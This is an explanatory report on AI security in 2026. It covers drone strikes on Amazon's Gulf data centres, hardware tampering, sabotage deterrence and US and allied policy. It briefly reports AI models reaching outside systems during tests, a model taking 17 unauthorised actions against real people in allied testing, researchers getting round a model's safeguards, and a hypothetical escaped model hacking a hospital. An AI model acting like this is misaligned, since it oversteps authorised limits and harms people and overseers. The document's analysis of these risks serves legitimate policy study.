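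### Why a few buildings matter so much

Companies train frontier models at a few very large sites because tens of thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. A site that draws one gigawatt uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the chips must shut down within minutes if the cooling fails. Users reach the models through fibre-optic cables, and many spare parts come from abroad. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. An enemy has to disrupt only one of these dependencies, and the easiest one to attack may be outside the site. For example, an operator that loses a large transformer may wait two years or more for a new one.

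Cloud companies prepare for accidents by dividing each region into "availability zones", groups of buildings with separate power. Suppose a region has three zones and each is down 0.1% of the time. If the failures are independent, two zones will be down together about 0.0003% of the time (3 × 0.001²), or about a minute and a half a year. This estimate doesn't cover attacks, because an enemy can choose to hit two zones on the same day.

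### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

On 1 March 2026, just after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Amazon reported that "objects" had struck one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire, according to The New Arab's *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by 'objects'*. Amazon soon acknowledged that drones had "directly struck" two sites there, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). A strike near a third site, in Bahrain, also caused damage.

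IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) reproduces Amazon's notices about how the backup plan failed. Amazon designed its storage service to survive the loss of one zone, and the service kept working normally after the first UAE zone lost power. The second zone failed less than a day later, and customers had great trouble saving or retrieving files. Databases, rented computers and the console customers use to manage their systems also failed or slowed down, partly because many of Amazon's services depend on its storage.

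| 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Two of three zones fail | One zone loses power |
| April | 37 services still disrupted at the end of the month | A second zone fails and the whole region goes down |
| September | Amazon gives up on data held only in one zone and keeps working on the other two | Amazon gives up on data held only in the region |
| Mid-November | Major outage continues | Major outage continues |

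The April count comes from Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, and the later entries come from Amazon's notices in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*. Amazon said that it could not restore the data and resources, but that it was replacing damaged equipment in the UAE and would give an update on Bahrain in early 2027. Some headlines in September made the broader claim that Amazon could not reactivate the sites.

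Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work before the second zone failed, but MongoDB, a database company that rents Amazon's computers, told customers in its notice *Impaired Cluster Operations* that they had no way to recover data held only in Bahrain. The Bahraini government had moved about 85% of its data to Amazon's local region, according to DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*. There appears to be no public figure for how much of that data it had also stored elsewhere.

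Iran's Revolutionary Guards, an arm of the Iranian state, claimed responsibility for the strikes and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). RUSI judges in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that Iran very probably hit the UAE sites on purpose, since its drones can easily hit a building of that size and its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise.

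The Guards' later claims need more caution. In April they said they had destroyed an Amazon site in Bahrain. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, according to UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central site with cruise missiles, but Euronews (2026) had no response from Amazon or from Bahraini and American officials. The region had already been down for three months, so outsiders could not have noticed a change in service.

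### Did the strikes stop any AI?

The strikes disrupted at least some AI work. The affected services in the UAE included SageMaker, which Amazon's customers use to build and run AI models. Feng, in *Claude's Global Outage*, argues that the strikes probably did not cause Claude's worldwide failure on 2 March, although many people blamed them. Feng's reason is that the failure mainly affected the website and logins, while the interface that other companies' software uses stayed largely available. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage (updated)* (2026) reports that some functions of that interface also failed. Neither account gives evidence connecting the failure with the Gulf.

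It is unknown whether the strikes affected military users. Amazon did not directly answer when DefenseScoop asked. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told the publication that Amazon keeps classified and sensitive American government work in the United States, but that contractors' data could have been in the damaged buildings. The US military's Maven Smart System, which contains AI tools, runs on Amazon's cloud. But RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites it hit were used for any military work.

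Iran's ignorance matters legally because an army may attack a building that serves both soldiers and civilians only under certain conditions, including that the military gain outweighs the civilian harm. An attacker can hardly make that judgement about a commercial data centre, because cloud companies don't publish customer lists and can move customers' work to another country within hours.

### Tampered hardware

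A state that makes or handles a data centre's equipment might be able to disable the centre without firing a weapon. Engineers can delete tampered software, but they may have to find and replace altered hardware piece by piece.

The most accessible target is probably the management controller, a small separate computer on a server's main board. Technicians use it to restart the server, reinstall its software or watch its screen remotely, even when the server is switched off. An intruder who controls it can do the same, and the server's own security software may not detect it. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described malware that hid in the controllers of HP servers and wiped their disks. In 2025 CISA added a flaw in a widely used brand of controller software to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited. In both cases there was no sign that anyone had altered the controllers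 at the factory.

Someone at a factory could also add a circuit to a chip, or an extra chip to a board, that leaks data or shuts the machine down when it receives a signal. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese operatives had put tiny chips on boards made for the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. The best-documented interceptions of computer equipment are American. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed NSA staff opening parcels of network equipment and installing surveillance implants before sending them on. In 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20 chip, and Nvidia said its chips have none.

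Power equipment often has a remote connection so that the manufacturer can maintain it. Anyone who controls that connection could switch off many units at once. Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese solar inverters and batteries. China's embassy in Washington called such claims a smear. An undocumented radio is a good reason to disconnect an inverter, but it could be a cheap part that the manufacturer forgot to list. Nobody has published evidence that China used one for sabotage.

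The lack of proven cases is not very reassuring, because a state would want to save a hidden off switch for a war. But a manufacturer that builds one into thousands of products takes a large risk, since discovery by a single customer could ruin its exports.

### Could the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

Some strategists think this vulnerability could be useful. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states will sabotage any rival project that threatens to produce overwhelmingly powerful AI, and that the prospect of sabotage will discourage such projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument has four premises:

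1. A state with vastly more powerful AI could threaten its rivals' survival, and so could a state that lost control of such an AI.
2. Rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait for it to succeed.
3. They are able to do so, through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strikes on data centres.
4. Governments can foresee all this, so they will not try to race ahead.

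The Gulf strikes support part of the third premise, since Iran disabled large data centres with drones. They provide little evidence about the fourth, because Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop an AI project.

One objection is that nobody knows where the threshold lies, because AI improves by degrees, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are most concerned about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research largely by themselves, and they want states to say in advance how they would escalate. This is better than a vague threat against "dangerous AI", but developers already use AI in their research, and a satellite can't show how much of that research AI is doing.

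A state might also hide its project or spread it across many sites. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider sabotage relatively easy and suggest inspections to make projects more transparent. Their case is good while frontier training needs sites that draw as much power as a city, but it would weaken if better methods let a small hidden site do the same work.

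The most serious objection to threatening data centres is the risk of escalation. A missile strike on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war between nuclear powers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states would try quieter methods first, and recommends building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counters that AI may improve surveillance and computer security until the quieter methods stop working. Deterrence would then depend only on the threat of missiles, which the paper calls "dangerously unstable". Quiet sabotage is also a poor warning, because a state that thinks a fire was an accident will rebuild and carry on.

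For MAIM to restrain both sides, the United States would have to leave its own best AI projects open to Chinese sabotage. But companies have good reason to protect those projects anyway, even if only against criminals, and each improvement in security would weaken the deterrent a little.

### What it costs to stay online

Keeping a copy of the data in another country was the defence that worked best in the Gulf. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that customers have to arrange such backups themselves. Storing a second copy of a model's weights costs very little, but it gives thieves another place to steal them from, which is why RAND advises companies to keep the weights in few places.

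The second site also needs chips to run the model. If a company divides its work equally among *n* sites and wants to survive the loss of any *k* of them, it needs this much spare capacity:

spare capacity = *k* / (*n* − *k*)

With three sites, a company must buy 50% more capacity than it normally uses to survive the loss of one. With ten sites, it needs only 11% more, or 25% more to survive the loss of two. Using more, smaller sites therefore saves on spare chips, but each site needs its own staff, guards and power connection. The company can use the spare chips for less urgent work that it can interrupt in an emergency, but not to serve regular paying customers. Justin Copie, an Amazon partner quoted by Haranas, says computing capacity for AI is already scarce.

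Training is harder to spread across data centres than everyday use. If two sites had to exchange two bytes for each of a trillion weights over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, each exchange would take 160 seconds, and a training run may need many thousands of exchanges. Engineers can make the sites exchange data less often, but the model may then learn less efficiently. Spreading work across sites also relies on cables. Gorman warns that the Gulf has few international fibre routes, so an enemy who cut them could leave customers unable to reach their backups.

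Physical protection is expensive. Fences and guards are meant to stop intruders, not missiles, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry’s vulnerability*. Outside estimates put the price of an Iranian Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000, while a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. Guns and cheaper interceptors narrow the gap, but air defences used for a data centre are unavailable for an airfield or a power station.

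The UAE is redesigning its largest AI project, a planned five-gigawatt complex near Abu Dhabi. Six people told Reuters that the war had forced the change, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that the new plan replaces a single ten-square-mile campus with smaller, hardened sites. The project may already have lost a tenant because of the uncertainty. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity but had not signed a lease by September, according to *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article on MSN.

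American companies could build data centres at home instead, beyond the range of Iran's drones but still exposed to hackers. They would give up the cheap land and energy that drew them to the Gulf, which RUSI notes the region still offers. Allied governments face a related choice about where to keep their own data. A law that keeps public records inside the country protects them from foreign courts and spies, but it also forbids moving them abroad, the step that rescued most of Amazon's customers. Estonia has a sensible compromise in its "data embassy", a store of government data in Luxembourg that remains under Estonian control.

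Buyers can inspect equipment for tampering before they install it. They can X-ray a board and compare it with a known good one, or check that a controller's software matches the manufacturer's signed version. If someone has altered 1% of a shipment of 10,000 boards, inspecting 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered board (1 − 0.99^300). If only one board has been altered, to target a particular customer, the chance is 3%. No practical inspection can check every circuit in a chip with billions of transistors. A cheaper defence is to keep management controllers on a separate network that outsiders can't reach, which makes a hidden controller backdoor much harder to use. Buying critical parts from two manufacturers costs more, because engineers have to maintain both kinds, but it prevents one manufacturer's hidden fault from stopping every site at once.

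## What have the United States and its allies put in place?

A company can buy spare chips and inspect its own servers, but it can't see what foreign intelligence services are planning or make its competitors share what they know. The US government has tried to fill these gaps mostly through advice and voluntary agreements, with two main exceptions. Congress has set security terms for the AI that the armed forces buy, and in June 2026 the Trump administration used export law to cut off foreigners, including allied governments, from Anthropic's strongest models.

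### Memorandum, guidance, plan and procurement law

In October 2024 President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI. It instructed the intelligence agencies to pay more attention to foreign threats against American AI developers. It also made the AI Safety Institute, the civilian body that later became CAISI, the companies' main contact for arranging voluntary tests of frontier models, and directed the NSA to develop classified tests of whether a model could help hackers. The memorandum bound agencies but not companies. By the end of 2024 the institute and its British counterpart had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

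*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA, CISA, the FBI and their Five Eyes partners published in April 2024, is voluntary guidance for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own computers. The agencies recommend checking the model's files for tampering, keeping the weights in a protected part of the network and watching how the model behaves. An organisation that rents access to a model over the internet can't follow much of this advice, because the weights and servers belong to someone else. The same agencies have since published guidance on training data and on AI agents.

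The AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes recommendations to federal agencies. Its security proposals include a centre where companies can share warnings about threats to AI, and tests of Chinese models for hidden behaviour. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek that September was one of the plan's first results. The plan also covers more than security, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* on a later order cites it for urging the removal of "onerous regulations".

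Congress can set firmer terms for the armed forces because it controls what they buy. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering such risks as disloyal staff, poisoned data, tampering and theft. It also bars DeepSeek's models from the Pentagon's systems, with some exceptions. Suppliers must meet the framework's requirements once these appear in their contracts. If Kestrel, the fictional satellite system, were an American purchase, its contractor might have to show where its copy of the language model came from. There appears to be no public evidence yet that these rules have kept a foreign state out of a military system. Congress passes such an act every year, so it can next tighten the rules in the act for fiscal 2027.

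The US government has also used procurement in a domestic dispute. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", making it the first American company to receive a label designed for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic is fighting the Pentagon in court, while its engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos against foreign targets. On 5 June 2026, a presidential directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Neither measure does much to keep foreign spies out, and both could leave the government with fewer suppliers.

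### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's main measure is Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its duties fall on federal officials.

| Who must act | What they must do | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Issue directives on cyber defence that civilian agencies must obey, and help hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive AI tools | 2 July |
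| Treasury, consulting the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | 2 July |
| Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with other agencies | Build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability | 1 August |
| The same agencies | Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | 1 August |
| The Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who hack with AI | None |

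A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using the classified test and consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer may let the government use it for up to 30 days and then help choose the "trusted partners" that get it next. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. News reports generally describe the 30 days as falling before public release.

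The order forbids using this scheme to create a compulsory licence for new models. But Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* points out that companies can't opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn its result. It quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order also gives companies no right they could enforce in court, and no way to appeal. The label carries no penalty, so for now the complaint is mostly about what officials might do with it later.

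An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, his AI adviser, called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a release. A month is enough to run a prepared set of tests, but it leaves little time to fix the flaws they find. OpenAI, for example, needed about two months to fix the ShadowLeak flaw in its research tool.

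### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, three days after the deadline, officials at the White House presented the voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, all of which agreed to it. The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), so what outsiders know comes from reports and unnamed sources.

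By those accounts, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan, however, that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should hand over a model when it is nearly ready to launch, not during training. Officials from several agencies carry out the review. The model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and even the company's staff face limits on using it.

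That last rule would make theft harder during the review. But a company may use a new model internally for months before it is ready to launch, and the framework, as reported, does little to stop a spy from stealing it during that time.

The framework appears not to cover open-weight models. Nolan notes that this leaves out the Chinese models that most worry US officials. That exclusion has a limited effect, because Alibaba is unlikely to submit a model voluntarily and US officials can download and test it once it is public. The exclusion matters more for American open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Developers of these American models worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

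Some of this secrecy makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do well on a published test, and a public list of trusted partners would show foreign spies where to break in. Those reasons don't apply to the definition of a covered model or to the steps of the review. The secrecy also keeps critics who want nearly opposite policies from checking what the companies agreed to. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, objects that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

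### Senator Warner's account

On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Government Executive (2026) had reported in May that Rudd had briefed Warner and the committee's chairman on Mythos, so Warner was in a position to know something about it. The claim also supported his argument for compulsory testing of frontier models before release.

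An unnamed American official gave the Associated Press a weaker version, which SecurityWeek published in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Mythos identified certain flaws within hours during an exercise with the intelligence agencies, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web (2026) notes that nobody claims an outsider got into the systems.

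Warner's words spread widely after *The Economist* quoted them. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then warned that "it would be a mistake to read that literally", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and regretted leaving out the caveats. Security Affairs stated the claim as fact in its headline, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*.

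The official's version is still serious, but it is easier to believe because it requires only an authorized red team and a model known to be good at finding flaws. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so a foreign service would have to get past that separation before it could use a similar model inside. The test may have skipped this step, since its purpose was to find flaws.

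### Repairing the flaws

The clearinghouse in Trump's order is meant to get software flaws repaired, since a model that finds flaws in hours helps defenders only if somebody fixes them. It is supposed to prevent several teams from scanning the same software, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the repairs. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can choose whether to take part.

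Checking the reports alone takes a lot of work. According to another SecurityWeek headline, Mythos detected 23,000 potential vulnerabilities in 1,000 open-source projects. If an expert needed an hour to check each one, the work would keep about 13 people busy for a year. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and they would have even less time for duplicate reports from three AI companies.

A central list of unrepaired flaws would also be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services. The NSA, which helps set up the clearinghouse, uses unrepaired flaws in its own spying. EternalBlue, a hacking tool the NSA had built around a flaw in Windows, leaked in 2017, and North Korean hackers then used it in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. The clearinghouse would be more credible if it published how many flaws it received, how many its members repaired and how long the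 repairs took. There appears to be no public record of these figures.

### The export ban

Ten days after Trump signed his voluntary scheme, his administration ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone.

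According to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos*, Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic later concluded that the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos. More than 100 security experts asked the administration to lift the directive. They argued that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that taking such tools from defenders would help America's adversaries.

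On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos again. Four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back.

Straight Arrow describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to an AI model, and says the legal basis is contested. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they can check their users' nationality. Most can't do this easily, because a customer's location is weak evidence of their nationality.

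The ban also makes the June order's testing scheme less voluntary in practice. Trump promised only that the scheme itself would not become a licence, so a developer that declines to share a model knows that the government could still use export law to stop its release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI complied, but said that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

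### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that developers of frontier models should set up:

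1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also prevent the model from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

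Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes a vague reference to future laws or regulations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord "a start", and Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

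The accord responds mainly to accidents, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The risks Mascellino lists do not include a foreign intelligence service stealing model weights, though an auditor examining a company's controls might notice poor security. The six signatories do not include Amazon or Microsoft, which run much of the computing that frontier models depend on. Neither Mascellino nor Basu mentions a deadline or a published audit, so outsiders have no simple way to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

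Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal efforts and keep America in the lead, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Trump had not said what powers it would have or outlined any specific actions or oversight. Treasury, the NSA, CISA and Commerce all have a part in AI security, so their work needs coordination, but a coordinator without stated powers may struggle to settle their disagreements.

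### The NSA and code-breaking research

In its December 2026 statement on working with AI companies, the NSA also denied that it was slowing the industry down. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) carries a Reuters account of reports that the companies had paused research on cryptography, the mathematics behind secret codes, under pressure from the agency. Reuters had also reported that the NSA was considering several restrictions:

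- Researchers would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work with AI.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in codes.
- The NSA would get the first look at any significant code-breaking result.

The NSA did not say in its statement whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The restrictions are therefore reported proposals, and companies have no public rule to obey or challenge.

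The NSA has a strong reason to want early warning. If an AI model found a weakness in a widely used code, banks and armies might need years to replace it, and a foreign service could meanwhile read messages it had already intercepted and stored. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it could be tempted to keep a weakness secret. It earned some suspicion in the 2000s by promoting a method of generating random numbers that cryptographers thought might contain a backdoor. NIST withdrew the method in 2014. American clearances normally require citizenship, so the first restriction would also shut out many of the companies' foreign-born researchers, while researchers abroad carried on.

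### A channel to Beijing

Some incidents require governments to talk to each other quickly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither government appears to have reported using the channel.

The channel would be most useful after an accident. Suppose an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network. The Chinese government might mistake this for an NSA operation and retaliate, and a prompt explanation could prevent that if Chinese officials believed it. The channel is much less useful against deliberate spying, because a government that denies stealing a model will also deny it there.

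### What the allies have

America's allies have chosen quite different rules.

| Ally | Main measures | Do they bind AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Tests by the AI Security Institute, and a 2025 code of practice on AI cyber security | No, both are voluntary |
| European Union | AI Act | Yes, for models sold in the EU |
| Australia | Advice from the Signals Directorate, and general laws that also cover AI | Only through the general laws |
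| Japan | A 2025 law on AI that asks companies to cooperate with the government | Weakly, as it has no fines |
| NATO | Principles for members' military use of AI | No, though NATO can set terms when it buys |

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and the buildings that house them, and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules. The act will also require protection against data poisoning and evasion attacks for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, but not until December 2027 at the earliest. Purely military systems are exempt, so an EU member's defence ministry could buy Kestrel without applying the act.

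None of these measures gives an ally a right to use an American model. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos, but the EU lost that access within days because of the export directive. The EU can set conditions for models that Anthropic sells in Europe, but it can't force the sale of a model that the US government has blocked.

The ban also cut off close intelligence partners. Australian security agencies had been using a preview of Mythos for about two weeks when the ban came, and they had still not regained access when Washington lifted it. The Australian Signals Directorate said only that it was working with the United States on the implications of such models. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access too, but by July it was testing Mythos 5 again. Nolan reports that the model took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations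 in those tests. American officials would presumably want to know about such findings, which is a good argument for giving allied testers access.

The American case for restricting access is that each new user creates another chance of theft or misuse. If Mythos can find flaws in classified networks within hours, a careless ministry in one allied country could put all the others at risk. This would justify checking an ally's security before sharing the model, but it is a poor reason for a ban based on nationality, which treated a cleared Australian intelligence officer like any other foreigner.

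Chatham House argues that shutting out allied testers weakens the evidence everyone needs in a shared crisis, and that restrictions won't stop such abilities from spreading. It also reports talks in the G7, a group of large, rich democracies that includes Japan, about a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the best models. This could give some allies more certainty about access, but countries outside the scheme would fall further behind in defending their networks.

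Allies also depend on American rules they can't read. The United States uses a classified test to decide which models count as covered, and American officials help choose who gets them early. A British hospital that plans its security around a new model can't find out whether the NSA will label the model as covered, or how long it might have to wait for access. NATO bought a version of the Maven system from the American company Palantir in 2025, so changes in American policy could affect the alliance's headquarters.

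An ally can reduce this dependence by using open-weight models, as Kestrel's designers did, because Washington can't switch off a downloaded copy. But the best of these models are Chinese, and an ally that doesn't trust them has to accept a weaker model or build its own. Niusha Shafiabady, an academic quoted by Information Age, wants Australia to develop local AI for this reason. A national model could keep working through an American ban, but it would probably be much worse than Mythos at finding flaws, the ability that allied defenders lost in June.

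### The NSA or a civilian agency?

Biden's memorandum made a civilian institute the companies' main contact. Trump's order gives the central decision to the NSA. NIST, which oversees the civilian testers, has only a consulting role, through the Commerce Department. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to put a civilian agency in charge. She told Nolan that AI governance belongs "where it can be seen and questioned, not buried inside the national security apparatus".

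The NSA's supporters can point out that its staff watch foreign hackers every day and can therefore judge whether a model would give those hackers something new. The staff can also test a model against classified networks and handle a company's secrets on protected computers. A civilian agency would need years to build the same abilities, or would have to borrow the NSA's staff. The NSA is also better placed than a standards body to warn an AI company about a particular foreign operation.

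The best argument on the civilian side is that the NSA has conflicting interests. It wants strong defences for American systems and good tools for breaking into foreign ones, and outsiders can't tell which aim is behind a secret decision to hold back a model. Foreign customers may also trust an American model less if an American spy agency approved it. Hacking is also only one of the dangers, and the NSA has no special expertise in judging whether a model could help someone make a biological virus or whether it gives hospitals reliable advice.

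The two roles can be separated. The NSA could run the classified hacking tests and pass its findings to a civilian agency, which would publish the definitions, hear appeals and report each year on how many models it had reviewed and how long the reviews took. This arrangement is close to the division of work in the 2024 memorandum, and it would keep the test itself secret. But the process would be slower when the two agencies disagreed, and companies would have to deal with another set of officials. Trahan's bill is one way to put a civilian agency in the lead but, like the bills on distillation, it will lapse in January unless it becomes law first.
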